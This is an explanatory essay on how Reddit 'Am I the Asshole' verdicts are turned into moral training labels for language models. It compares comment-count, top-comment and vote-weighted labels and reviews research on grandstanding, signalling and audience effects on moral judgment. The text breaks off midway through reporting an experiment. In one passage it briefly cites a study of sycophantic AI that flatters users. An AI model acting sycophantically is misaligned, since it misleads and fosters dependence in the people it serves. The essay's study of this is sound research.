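# Forum Moral Verdicts as Training Data for AI: How Reputation Incentives Distort Them and What Can Correct Them

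## How forum threads become moral training labels

Researchers who want to teach a computer program about right and wrong need thousands of examples of moral judgment, each with an answer. One large public source is r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a community on the discussion site Reddit where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The strangers reply, and other readers vote on the replies. Several datasets turn material from these threads into moral labels, which researchers use to train and test language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

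People who judge others in public may win votes and praise or be attacked for what they say. This could distort their verdicts, and a model trained on those verdicts could learn the distortion. How much of this can happen depends on how dataset makers turned threads into labels, and their methods were quite different.

### The forum and its verdicts

AITA grew from 234 posts a year in 2014 to well over 100,000 by the end of the decade. In August 2026 its front page displayed 2.8 million weekly visitors and 130,000 weekly contributions, according to Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. A thread begins with a post. Its title opens with "AITA" or, for something the poster has yet to do, "WIBTA" (would I be the asshole), and the body tells the story. One poster asked about hiding from a partner the fact of being a millionaire.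 Readers then reply with a code and, usually, their reasons:

- YTA ("you're the asshole"): the poster is wrong.
- NTA ("not the asshole"): the poster is not to blame and the other party is.
- ESH ("everyone sucks here"): everyone is wrong.
- NAH ("no assholes here"): no one is wrong.
- INFO: the post leaves out something a judge would need.

Two papers define NTA differently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as blaming the other party, which separates it from NAH. Goglia and Vega (2024), in *Structure and dynamics of growing networks of Reddit threads*, define it more weakly, as a judgment that the poster did not behave immorally. Commenters presumably use it both ways, but a dataset's makers have to pick one definition.

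A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Under the forum's guidelines, as Goglia and Vega describe them, readers should upvote judgments they agree with and downvote only spam, harassment and off-topic comments. Moderators have little means of enforcing this because Reddit does not show who cast a vote. Votes also count toward each user's public total, called karma, and Reddit's usual sort orders put well-liked comments near the top of the page, where readers see them first. Reddit says the culture of its communities is shaped explicitly by moderators' rules and implicitly by upvotes and downvotes.

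After a fixed wait, a bot attaches the winning code to the post as a tag, or "flair". The Ringer (2020) reported a wait of 24 hours; accounts from 2022 onwards report 18. Only top-level comments (direct replies to the post) count, and each should contain exactly one code. A bot pins a comment with links to these rules at the top of every thread.

Published accounts disagree about how the bot picks the winner. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022), citing the forum's own FAQ, reports that it copies the code from the highest-scoring comment. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) reports that it adds up the upvotes on all comments that share a code. Diggit Magazine's *r/AmItheAsshole* describes a bot that works out the most popular judgment, which fits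 either account. The top-comment account seems more likely to be right because it comes from the forum's own documentation and matches how the forum hands out rewards.

Those rewards go to single comments. Whoever writes the top comment earns a point towards a public rank displayed beside their username. According to *amitheasshole flairs*, a page of statistics built on data from the forum's bot, about 114,000 users hold the lowest rank, which takes one point, and one user holds the highest, which takes 1,500. A user who wants to rise therefore has to comment early. Over five months in 2022 and 2023, the eventual top comment went up on average 14.5 minutes after the post, in a contest that stays open for 18 hours.

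A *top-comment label* is a label taken from the winning comment. It is the simplest kind to collect, and researchers still use it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses the top comment as a proxy for ground truth on 2,000 posts where the verdict was YTA.

### What training on labels involves

Training a model on labels means showing it many pairs of text and answer and adjusting it until its own answers come close. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) took language models that had already learned general English from large text collections and trained them further on moral examples, a step called fine-tuning. For each scenario, the model outputs a probability for every possible label. A formula called the loss compares this output with the training target, the output the model is supposed to reproduce.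 A common choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the recorded label. If that label is "not wrong" and the model gave it 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if the model gave it 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset. The procedure does not check whether the labels are good. If popular comments determined them, the model learns to predict what popular comments would conclude, whether or not the commenters meant what they wrote.

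### Labels from counting comments

Scruples is the dataset that stays closest to the commenters. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, took AITA threads from November 2018 to April 2019 and ended up with 32,766 stories, which they call anecdotes, and 626,714 judgments. Their steps were roughly these:

1. Drop deleted posts, moderators' notices and very short texts. More than half of the posts in a hand-checked sample were material of this kind, and so was a fifth of the comments.
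2. Recover the original text of each post from a copy that a bot keeps in the comments. Posters sometimes edit their story after reading the replies, and an edited story can give away the verdict.
3. Keep only top-level comments, for relevance and so that the judgments would be more independent of each other.
4. Search each comment for a code by pattern matching, and translate the codes into classes: YTA becomes AUTHOR, NTA becomes OTHER, and so on.
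5. Count each comment once.

The result is a *comment-count label*, in which each comment counts equally regardless of its upvotes. For each anecdote, Lourie and colleagues publish both the full tally and the class with the most comments, so users can train on the whole distribution of verdicts or only the most common one.

Their own illustration is a person who shut the door on an insurance salesperson after saying "Sorry, not interested". Seven commenters judged it, all seven for NTA, and the dataset therefore records seven votes for OTHER, with the salesperson as the one in the wrong. The salesperson had knocked on a door. It's easy to imagine that some of the seven only meant that the poster had done nothing bad, in which case the translation step has added a piece of blame that nobody expressed. (They could have written NAH, but NTA is the habitual way to clear someone.)

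The tallies are also small. The median anecdote has eight judgments, against a mean of about 19, so a minority of busy threads supplies much of the total. Lourie and colleagues model each judgment as an independent random draw from the anecdote's own set of probabilities, one per class. If opinion on a post is evenly split, eight independent comments give a share with a standard error of about 18 percentage points. That noise averages out over thousands of anecdotes. But if commenters follow earlier comments, the draws are no longer independent, and the errors can be in the same direction across many threads. Counting only top-level comments removes direct replies to other commenters, but not the influence of comments that someone read before writing their own.

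Pattern matching adds a smaller error. In the hand-checked sample, it identified 94% of OTHER comments and 86% of NO ONE comments, so the counts slightly understate how often commenters said nobody was at fault.

Counting comments remains common in newer work. Chen and colleagues drew 54,827 judgments from 135 threads, each with at least 50 verdicts, and measured controversy as the share of comments on the losing side. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) keeps a separate verdict for each of 126,716 comments on 36,163 posts instead of merging them into one label per post.

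### Labels from adding up votes

Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Only the part on commonsense morality uses Reddit posts. It combines about 10,000 short scenarios from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with about 11,000 longer ones from AITA. The model's task is to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have done what they did.

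For the long scenarios, Hendrycks and colleagues totaled the upvotes on comments that clearly judged the poster, counting each judgment separately. This gives a *vote-weighted label*. They kept only posts with at least 100 votes in total and at least 95% of them for the same judgment. They removed highly sexual or political posts, then discarded examples until "wrong" and "not wrong" were equally common. As a result, the dataset doesn't show that AITA commenters clear posters more often than they condemn them.

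Forum votes determine both which verdict becomes the label and whether a post enters the dataset at all. The 95% filter is meant to exclude ambiguous dilemmas, a reasonable aim for a test of basic moral knowledge. But 95% of the votes may not represent 95% of the voters, because a reader who upvotes five NTA comments adds five votes to the NTA total. Under the rule as stated in the paper's appendix, a single comment with 100 upvotes could be enough for a post to meet both thresholds if nobody upvoted a dissenting comment.

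Hendrycks and colleagues report in their appendix that a judgment's total was sometimes negative, and that they set it to zero when this happened. A total can be negative only if it is a net score, with downvotes subtracted from upvotes. So when readers downvote a YTA comment because they disagree with it, their votes shrink the YTA total and add nothing to NTA. A heavily downvoted verdict ends up looking like one that nobody proposed, and the agreement on the other side looks closer to complete.

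Some researchers combine the rules. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses the flair the forum displays as the label and the winning flair's share of the votes as the measure of consensus.

### Forum stories with paid judges

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) uses the forum's post titles but not its verdicts. About 30,000 of its 104,000 one-sentence situations are AITA titles with the opening "AITA for" removed. The others came from a Reddit confessions forum, a collection of everyday short stories and headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. Paid workers read each sentence and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind, each with a judgment and an action. For the title of a post about uninviting a friend from a wedding after the friend had disparaged the marriage, they wrote that people who pay for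 a celebration may invite whomever they want, and also that withdrawing a wedding invitation is tacky.

Workers produced 292,000 such rules. In a second round, workers marked each rule for things like how bad the action is, how many people would agree, and how much social pressure surrounds it. Forbes and colleagues state in their appendix that they did not use any of the forum's own judgments, so neither comments nor votes affect the labels. The forum still influences the choice of subject, since a person who writes an AITA title is already arguing their case to a particular audience. The workers also judged from only one line, which is a real drawback because the commenters had the whole story. Scruples has a companion dataset of this type, in which workers picked the less ethical of two actions taken from AITA titles.

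The largest collection is the Commonsense Norm Bank, which Jiang and colleagues (2021) compiled to train their model, Delphi. It merges datasets of the kinds described above into 1.7 million examples of moral judgment. Nguyen and colleagues note that parts of AITA were among Delphi's training sources. But items derived from Social Chemistry 101 contain a paid worker's judgment about a Reddit title, not the forum's. Upvotes could have influenced only the items derived from long ETHICS scenarios, and commenters' verdicts could have influenced only those items and the ones derived from Scruples anecdotes. The total doesn't show how large either share is, so anyone claiming forum bias in the Norm Bank has to specify which items they mean.

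### A thread on which the rules disagree

Suppose twenty people leave top-level comments with a code in a thread. Eleven write YTA, and their comments get 40 votes in total. Nine write NTA, and their comments get 960 votes, 900 of them on one comment.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Comment count | 11 of 20 comments | YTA, with 55% |
| Top comment | the comment with 900 votes | NTA |
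| Vote-weighted | 960 of 1,000 votes | NTA, with 96% |

The method of Lourie and colleagues treats this thread as a divided case that leans against the poster. A model trained on the whole distribution does best if it gives NTA a probability of 0.45. Under the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, the same thread clears both thresholds and enters the dataset as a case that no reasonable person would dispute. The training target for "not wrong" is then 1, so training penalizes a model that outputs 0.45.

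Without the one popular comment, NTA has 60 votes out of 100, so the post fails the 95% filter and drops out of the dataset. The share of comments judging YTA rises only from 55% to 58%.

It's unclear which label is closer to what the community thinks, because the thread alone can't show how many of the 900 upvotes express moral agreement. There is a decent case for the votes, since far more people vote than comment. If all 900 voters read the story and agreed with the verdict, it would be strange to let eleven commenters outweigh them. But an upvote goes to a whole comment, and someone may give it for the joke in the second line, for a moving personal story, or because the comment was the first one on the page and seemed fine. Votes also depend on how many people saw the comment, and people are more likely to see comments that already have votes.

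Merging the codes can also flip a label. Chen and colleagues, like several other teams, count ESH as YTA and NAH as NTA to get a yes-or-no answer on whether the poster was at fault. Suppose 100 comments divide into 40 NTA, 35 YTA and 25 ESH. NTA wins when the five classes are kept separate, but merging them into two puts the poster at fault by 60 to 40.

### Where reputation can enter

Reputation can affect a label at three points along this path, and the first is the decision to comment. The forum's counter showed about one contribution for every 21 weekly visitors, and Goglia and Vega found that on average only half of the participants in a thread give a verdict, so the people who judge are self-selected. If someone who privately thinks YTA sees a page of NTA comments and decides that arguing isn't worth it, their judgment is missing from the comment count, and like-minded readers can't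 upvote it. This can affect every label built from forum verdicts.

Those who do comment may type a code that differs from their private judgment, the verdict they would give with no audience and without seeing anyone else's. Karma and public ranks reward comments that the crowd will like. Labels based on comment counts do not correct for this. In the invented thread, the result would reverse if two commenters switched from YTA to NTA to stay out of trouble.

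Readers then vote on the comments. A confident or indignant comment may get more votes than a careful one with the same verdict, and a comment posted in the first 15 minutes has most of a day to collect them. These differences directly affect labels that are taken from the top comment or weighted by votes. Scruples labels don't include votes, but late commenters could have read the popular verdicts before writing their own. The thread's votes can't affect the judgments in Social Chemistry 101, because the workers who wrote them saw only the thread's title.

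## Why public approval could change a moral verdict

Calling a forum verdict distorted means comparing it with another verdict, and there are at least three to choose from. Suppose a woman reads an AITA post by a man who told his sister not to bring her new boyfriend to a family dinner. She comments NTA, but she privately finds him petty and would have said YTA with no audience. If she slept on it and considered the sister's behaviour too, she might settle on ESH. If the question has a correct answer, it could be NAH. A researcher who says that the wish for approval distorted her comment therefore has to specify which of these verdicts they are comparing it with.

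### Private, reflective and correct verdicts

The gap between her comment and her private judgment is the simplest one. It depends only on whether the audience changed what she said.

Without an audience, she would give her private judgment, which can still be far from the verdict she would reach on reflection. Philosophers often connect reflection with impartiality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, Hume thought that people who judge morally set aside their own interests in imagination and consider how an action affects everyone. Wanting upvotes is only one such interest. A reader whose own brother once snubbed her may be unfair to this man even when nobody is watching.

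Most people would like a moral dataset to contain correct answers, and an audience can push a comment towards the correct one. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out that prejudice against Roma people is present in much of Europe and held by most people in some areas. They consider such discrimination unethical. Someone who shares the prejudice might keep it out of a public comment for fear of attack. The comment would then distort this person's private judgment but be closer to what Talat and colleagues see as the correct answer.

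### Can a dataset merely describe?

Makers of moral datasets can reply that they never claimed to have the correct answers. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) make this defence in full in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They trained Delphi to predict the moral judgments of US participants, and they call the approach "bottom-up" and descriptive because the model learns from people's judgments of particular cases instead of from written principles. They chose this approach because AI systems have trouble applying abstract rules that conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and because researchers who start from many people's judgments are less likely to build in their own values. They publish their dataset, the Norm Bank, as a record of what particular participants judged, without necessarily endorsing those judgments. They accept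 that a model trained this way will pick up the prejudices its judges share, and they propose correcting it with top-down principles.

Forum votes contributed little to Delphi, since only about 21,000 of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million items come from ETHICS, the only source that used such votes. But the defence would apply equally to forum labels, since a dataset maker could say that AITA labels record what AITA users said.

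Talat and colleagues reply that the description turns into a prescription once a model starts giving verdicts. At best, they say, a trained model gives the answers that a poll of the same population would have found when the data was collected. Someone could use the model to measure what that population thought, but would have to justify doing so by comparing it with surveys and other established methods. Delphi, however, answers questions about new situations with phrases like "it's wrong". Whatever its makers intended, such an answer is a norm because it ranks one way of acting below another.

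Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average answer as the right one. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was very close, but the ox had an actual weight to compare it with. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, and they describe a moral model built from existing judgments as "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to argue back.

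This is a good argument against asking Delphi for advice. It is weaker against a researcher who uses a model to estimate that 70% of AITA commenters would say YTA, because that researcher hasn't told anyone what to do. So the descriptive defence can work for a dataset but fail for a chatbot trained on it.

Engineers also have no ground truth for moral verdicts, meaning no reliable answer against which to check a label or a prediction. Anyone can check a rain forecast by waiting a day, but nobody can check a verdict on the man and his sister that way, and philosophers disagree about what would make one correct. Removing bad labels from the data doesn't avoid the problem, because whoever removes them needs a moral theory, or just their own intuitions, to decide which ones are bad.

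Researchers can still test public verdicts against private ones. They could randomly assign people to judge the same AITA posts either in public, with votes and visible replies, or in private. If the two groups give different verdicts on average, the public setting caused the difference. This result doesn't depend on what moral judgments are or what, if anything, makes them true, so someone who believes in objective moral facts and someone who thinks moral talk only expresses attitudes can both accept it.

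The test has limits. People in the private group still know that a researcher will see their answers. Random assignment can show that the average verdict shifted, but not which people changed theirs. Some people may also have no verdict until they start typing one, so they have no private judgment for the audience to change.

Even the purely descriptive defence needs a test like this. A forum label is almost certainly accurate as a record of what people write in front of other AITA users, but it can misrepresent what they think, and dataset users easily confuse the two. Jiang and colleagues trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgments of many cases and looking for the pattern in them. Rawls wanted judges who had nothing to gain or lose by their answer. Commenters who earn karma and public rank for popular verdicts don't meet that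 condition.

### Grandstanding

*Moral Grandstanding* (Tosi and Warmke, 2016) gives the best-known account of how the wish for approval enters moral talk. It defines a grandstander as someone who has a *recognition desire*, meaning they want others to think well of their moral qualities or their group's, and who makes a *grandstanding expression*, a contribution to public moral discussion intended to satisfy that desire.

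The desire doesn't have to be the only motive, or even the strongest. Somebody may want to help the labour movement and also want credit for caring about workers. Tosi and Warmke count it as grandstanding if the speaker would be disappointed to learn that nobody thought better of them. The speaker doesn't have to believe in their own virtue either, so a politician who fakes sympathy for factory workers to impress voters is also grandstanding.

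Tosi and Warmke describe five forms that grandstanding typically takes. They could affect labels in quite different ways.

**Piling on** means repeating what others have already said to be seen on the right side. In their example, everyone in a discussion already supports a petition, and one more person announces wholehearted support and mentions the right side of history. On AITA, this would be the sixtieth NTA comment that gives no new reason. Each such comment counts as much as any other, so piling on directly inflates the majority's share.

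In **ramping up**, people try to outdo each other with increasingly strong claims. One person says a senator deserves public censure, the next demands removal from office, and a third suggests criminal charges. The verdict codes don't record much of this escalation, because a furious YTA and a mild YTA get the same code. Ramping up changes a comment-count label only if it changes someone's verdict, for instance from NAH to YTA.

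**Trumping up** means claiming to find a moral problem where there isn't one. The speaker shows off a keen moral sense by seeming to notice what everyone else missed. This would turn NAH verdicts into accusations, and it is the form that would make the label most plainly wrong. But to identify a case, a researcher has to know that the conduct was innocent, which again requires a correct answer.

**Excessive outrage** works as a display because people who feel strongly about an issue usually hold stronger moral convictions about it. This gives an audience some reason to take anger as a sign of moral seriousness, which a speaker can exploit. Osler (2023), in *WTF?!*, adds that by expressing indignation, the kind of moral anger that includes disbelief, speakers show an audience what they value and position themselves as morally superior. Outrage doesn't change a comment's code, so it affects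 the comment's weight in a label only through votes.

**Claims of self-evidence**, such as "if you can't see this, I won't discuss it with you", make doubt look like a moral defect. On AITA, they would presumably discourage people from asking for more information or disagreeing.

Tosi and Warmke explain several of these forms by social comparison, people's habit of judging themselves against others. A person who thinks she is more caring than most can't know how caring she needs to sound until others have spoken, and then she adjusts what she says. An AITA commenter who reads the thread before replying is in the same position.

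Counting these five forms in a dataset would not measure grandstanding, because grandstanding is defined by its motive, which Tosi and Warmke call hard to detect in *Moralising to Impress* (2020). They also allow that a newcomer may see grandstanders at work, take theirs to be the proper way to discuss morality, and copy them in good faith. The newcomer's comment could match a grandstander's word for word. Someone who writes "I can't believe anyone would defend this" may also be expressing sincere disbelief.

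Grandstanding doesn't necessarily distort a verdict either. Grandstanders can speak the truth, as Tosi and Warmke say, and they can also say what they privately think. If the woman in the opening example had privately thought NTA and posted it mainly to be admired, her label would have been accurate despite her vain motive. For training data, the number of grandstanders matters less than the number of people who would have given a different verdict, or none, without an audience.

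### The case for signalling

Several philosophers think Tosi and Warmke are too pessimistic. These philosophers usually discuss "virtue signalling", which *Green and Generous* (Fisher, Komatsu and colleagues, 2026) defines as publicly expressing moral values to gain social approval. The paper distinguishes this from grandstanding by saying that grandstanders want status, whereas virtue signallers want to look morally respectable. That distinction is hard to reconcile with Tosi and Warmke's 2016 definition of grandstanding, which is also about looking morally respectable. In the broader sense, signalling means conveying a hidden trait to an audience, which doesn't require a wish to look respectable.

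Neil Levy, whose defence Osler summarises, argues that showing one's commitment to norms is part of what moral discussion is for. People are reasonably more confident in a moral view when others share it, so a public statement of agreement gives them useful evidence. He also thinks that moral anger is hard to fake. Faking it is easier online, but many people on Twitter and Facebook post under their own names and have a reputation to lose, so he sees little reason to think that a large proportion are deceiving others.

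Part of this applies to AITA. If sixty people independently think the man did nothing wrong, their sixty comments are better evidence of opinion than one, even if the later comments add no new argument. For a dataset maker who counts comments, a sincere comment that joins a pile-on is like a survey response. Levy's point about names applies less well, because Reddit users mostly post under pseudonyms. They can have karma and a rank to protect, but they can also abandon their accounts.

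The defence also depends on the signals being informative. *What's wrong with virtue signaling?* replies to Levy and to Evan Westra, another defender, that virtue signalling tends to undermine the evidence people normally get from each other's testimony. For example, sixty agreeing comments are strong evidence if each writer would have disagreed had they thought differently. If forty of them would have written NTA regardless, the useful sample is closer to twenty, and readers can't tell which comments belong to it.

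*Intellectual Virtue Signaling* (Levy, 2023) argues that advertising one's supposed intellectual virtues is far more likely to do harm than moral virtue signaling, partly because it gives contrarian opinions too much prominence. A commenter who wants to look clever has a reason to find an angle nobody else saw, even one that goes against the majority, so seeking reputation doesn't always produce conformity.

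A commenter can also reasonably change her mind after reading the thread. In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore the view that other people's moral verdicts can never justify forming a judgment but can sometimes justify revising one. On this view, a commenter who thinks YTA, sees that almost everyone disagrees and returns to the post with less confidence is reasoning well. Her final comment differs from her private judgment, as defined here, because other people gave her a reason to reconsider.

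### Condemnation as proof of character

Grandstanding is about what speakers want, but a separate theory explains why condemning strangers could benefit even people who aren't thinking about their reputation. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) try to explain why people often give something up to punish someone who has wronged a third person, although they have nothing obvious to gain. They argue that punishing selfishness suggests that the punisher isn't selfish.

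In their mathematical model, a Signaller decides whether to punish, and a Chooser who sees the decision chooses whether to take the Signaller as a partner. Some Signallers are trustworthy, which here means they do better by cooperating with a partner who trusts them. The others are exploitative, and the Chooser can't tell which are which. Punishing is a small burden for some Signallers and a large one for others, and the trustworthy are more likely to face the small burden. One reason is that they have more partners, who can protect them if the punished person retaliates.

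Suppose 50 of 100 Signallers are trustworthy and 50 are exploitative, and that 40% of the trustworthy and 10% of the exploitative would lose little by punishing. If only they punish, the punishers are 20 trustworthy and 5 exploitative Signallers. Suppose also that a Chooser gains 1 from a trustworthy partner and loses 2 from an exploitative one. Accepting every punisher then yields 20 − 10 = 10, while accepting the 30 trustworthy and 45 exploitative Signallers who didn't punish yields 30 − 90 = −60. Choosers therefore do best by accepting only punishers, and once they do, punishing is worth a small loss because it wins partners.

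In general, a punisher is a good bet if

*P*(small cost | trustworthy) / *P*(small cost | exploitative) > *c* / *b*

where *b* is the expected gain and *c* the expected loss from accepting a random Signaller. In the example the left side is 4 and the right side is 2. For punishing to be necessary as well as sufficient, accepting a non-punisher must also be a losing bet, as it is here.

Jordan and colleagues then tested the idea with money, using 397 pairs of participants on Mechanical Turk. In each pair, the Signaller could first pay to punish a player who had refused to share with someone else. The Chooser then decided how much money to send the Signaller, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the Signaller decided how much to give back. Choosers sent punishers 16 percentage points more than non-punishers, and this extra trust was justified because punishers returned 8 percentage points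 more.

The effect shrank in another version where Signallers had a better way to show their character, which was to share money themselves. In that version 30% of them punished, compared with 41% when punishing was the only option. Choosers sent punishers only 4 points more than non-punishers, and punishers no longer returned more than non-punishers did. Signallers who shared money received 37 points more than those who didn't.

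People can signal without calculating the benefit. Jordan and colleagues suggest that the immediate motive may be moral outrage, and that the habit can spill over into anonymous settings where there is no reputation to gain. This makes the theory more relevant to a pseudonymous forum. Because signalling need not be deliberate, asking commenters whether they were trying to impress anyone would not settle whether they were signalling.

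But the theory applies only if punishing someone requires a sacrifice, or at least a greater sacrifice from exploitative people. Typing YTA takes seconds. The main downside is the risk of downvotes and hostile replies, which falls on whoever disagrees with the crowd, trustworthy or not. Joining a condemnation the whole thread already shares carries almost no risk, so readers should learn very little from it about the person who writes it.

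The theory also gives no clear reason to expect public AITA verdicts to favour YTA over NTA. A commenter can condemn bad behaviour with either, since YTA blames the poster and NTA can blame the other party. NAH and INFO blame no one, so if condemnation earns trust, they should be rarer in public than in private.

Later work suggests that condemning wrongdoers earns less trust than helping does. In 24 studies with 21,296 participants, Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021) found that observers, even punitive ones, preferred to cooperate with people who compensated victims over people who punished wrongdoers (*Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*). *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports an experiment in which people spent more on both punishing and helping when someone would see it, but the increase was larger for helping. Engeler and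 Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, found that helpers seem more trustworthy when they act without first checking the cost to themselves, but punishers do not.

The closest thing to helping someone on AITA is comforting them, and the poster is usually the only party to the conflict who is there to comfort. This could pull public verdicts towards NTA, though that is a guess. People can perform kindness for approval as well as outrage, and kindness is apparently rewarded more, so "people perform outrage for approval" is too simple a summary of this research.

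### A commenter's choice

Whatever the motive, the decision to comment can be written as a small sum. Suppose a reader has a private judgment and can post it, post the opposite, or say nothing. Let *h* be the satisfaction of saying what she believes, *k* the effort of writing, *A* the approval she expects and *r* the weight she puts on approval. Silence is worth 0. An honest comment is worth

*h* + *rA* − *k*

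and a false one is worth −*h* + *rA*′ − *k*, where *A*′ is the approval she expects for the opposite verdict.

To put invented numbers on this, let *h* be 3 and *k* be 1. The reader thinks YTA and believes that six readers in ten think NTA. Count approval as supporters minus opponents among ten readers, which makes it −2 for YTA and +2 for NTA. Her best choice then depends on how much she cares about approval:

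| Weight on approval (*r*) | Post YTA (honest) | Say nothing | Post NTA (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **1** | 0 | −3 |
| 1.5 | −1 | **0** | −1 |
| 2.5 | −3 | 0 | **1** |

With these values, a reader has to care a great deal about approval before she'll say something she doesn't believe, but much less before she'll stay quiet. A reader who thinks NTA doesn't face this dilemma because her honest comment is also the popular one.

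Suppose 100 people read the post, and 60 privately judge it NTA and 40 judge it YTA. All 60 in the majority comment. In the minority, 10 people have a weight of 0.5 and comment, while the other 30 have a weight of 1.5 and don't. The thread then has 60 NTA comments and 10 YTA comments, so a label based on comment counts would record 86% agreement on NTA.

Now suppose each NTA comment draws four votes and each YTA comment draws one. The totals are 240 to 10, so a vote-weighted label records 96% agreement, enough to pass the 95% filter in ETHICS. The dataset now contains the post as a clear case, although private opinion was split 60 to 40. Every commenter posted an honest verdict, and every voter may have upvoted something they agreed with.

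The jump from 60% to 96% agreement is easier to follow in odds. Private opinion favours NTA by 1.5 to 1. Silence cuts the minority to a quarter of its size, which multiplies the odds by four, to 6 to 1. The votes multiply them by four again, to 24 to 1. Either step alone would leave agreement at 86%, too low for the post to pass the filter.

Only the silence comes from a reputation incentive, because votes are anonymous and can't improve a voter's reputation. Agreement alone can't explain the fourfold difference in votes. If all 100 readers upvoted every comment they agreed with, an NTA comment would get 60 votes and a YTA comment 40, only one and a half times as many. The rest of the difference would have to come from another factor, such as the position of comments on the page.

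The top-comment label still matches the majority, since most readers did think NTA, and only the degree of agreement is wrong. The label can flip only if people are mistaken about which side is popular. For example, the first few commenters might happen to think YTA, and later readers might take this for the general view. The 60 readers who think NTA would then feel outnumbered. If three quarters of them stay silent, the comments come out at 40 to 15 for YTA, and with the same difference in votes the totals are 160 to 15. The label now contradicts the majority, though 91% agreement is too low to pass the ETHICS filter.

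How realistic the silence is depends on the forum. Tosi and Warmke (2021), in *Moral Grandstanding as a Threat to Free Expression*, argue that grandstanding makes people less likely to challenge popular views. In the model, this corresponds to a more negative *A* for the minority. But the 30 silent readers might also have said nothing because someone had already made their point or because they cared less about the case, and the finished thread would look the same.

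An audience might also improve the comments that people do write. A reader who expects a challenge may reread the post, consider the sister's side and find that her first reaction was unfair. Her public verdict would then differ from her private one because she thought harder, and it would be closer to her reflective judgment. This seems most likely when she can't tell what the audience believes, because then she can prepare only by finding good reasons. When the page already shows forty comments for NTA, she can avoid criticism more easily by agreeing or closing the tab.

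## Experiments and surveys on approval, outrage and conformity

In the example of the man and his sister, the weight each reader puts on approval is an invented number. Psychologists have studied in several ways how much weight real people put on it. Most of their studies used political tweets, news comments or life-and-death dilemmas. Chen and colleagues used AITA posts, but their participants had no audience.

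### Judging with and without an audience

Researchers who compare public with private verdicts have mostly used sacrificial dilemmas, which ask, for example, whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. Lee, Sul and Kim (2018), in *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, explain that refusing to kill makes a person seem warm, while accepting makes them seem competent. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) found that refusing also makes someone seem more trustworthy.

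Rom and Conway (2018), in *The strategic moral self*, ran seven studies on whether people know how their moral answers affect what others think of them, and whether they use that knowledge. Participants predicted these effects correctly. They shifted their public answers, but not their private ones, towards looking warm when the situation favoured warmth and towards looking competent when it favoured competence. Jin and Peng (2021), in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, found something similar among Chinese students preparing for a job interview. Those who expected a job that calls for warmth refused the sacrifice more often, and those who expected one that calls for competence accepted it more often.

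In both cases, participants had a fair idea of what would impress others. The evidence is much weaker for people who know only that someone is watching. Lee, Sul and Kim gave 48 Korean students 50 dilemmas, 15 of which had no moral content. They told half the students that, because of a technical fault, two experimenters in another cubicle would see their answers on a linked screen and write them down. They told the other half that the computer would encrypt their answers and keep them anonymous. Nobody watched either group. The students who thought they were being watched refused more often to sacrifice someone, especially when that meant hurting the person directly. They also took longer and felt less sure of their answers.

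This result hasn't held up. Szumowska and colleagues repeated the study in 2026, and an atlas of replications lists their attempt as failed (FORRT, *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*). In the original, being watched mattered most for dilemmas about direct bodily harm, but in the replication its effect did not detectably differ between types of dilemma (*p* = 0.77). The replication's reported degrees of freedom imply about 156 participants, more than three times as many as in the original. In *You can't judge me!*, Sterna, Pilarczyk and colleagues (2024) gave 62 people most of the same dilemmas in virtual reality and found that a realistic virtual observer made no difference either. That is weaker evidence against an audience effect, since a virtual character can't think badly of anyone.

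These findings are consistent if people adjust their answers mainly when they know what the audience wants. A job candidate knows roughly what the employer is looking for, whereas a student with two silent observers next door has to guess. AITA commenters can see on the page what the audience likes, so they are probably more like the job candidate. But this is only one possible explanation, and the replication may have failed just because the original effect was a fluke in a small sample.

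### Seeing how others judged

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when people learn how a crowd judged the same case. They recruited 2,159 adults through Prolific, an online pool of paid research participants, and gave each of them two of 135 AITA dilemmas. Participants decided whether the poster was at fault and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. They then saw one of four randomly chosen screens and answered again. One screen showed the share of AITA commenters who agreed and disagreed with the participant. Another showed the share of commenters on each side who sounded certain, and a third showed both kinds of information. The control group saw nothing about other people and picked a topic label for the story instead.

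Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the participant switched verdict or became less confident. They counted it as strengthened if the participant kept the verdict and became more confident.

| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side sounded | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How opinion was split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
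| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The strengthening figures exclude people who were already fully confident. Some people change their answer simply because someone asks them twice, so after comparison with the control group, the split itself accounts for about 10.6 of the 15.9 percentage points.

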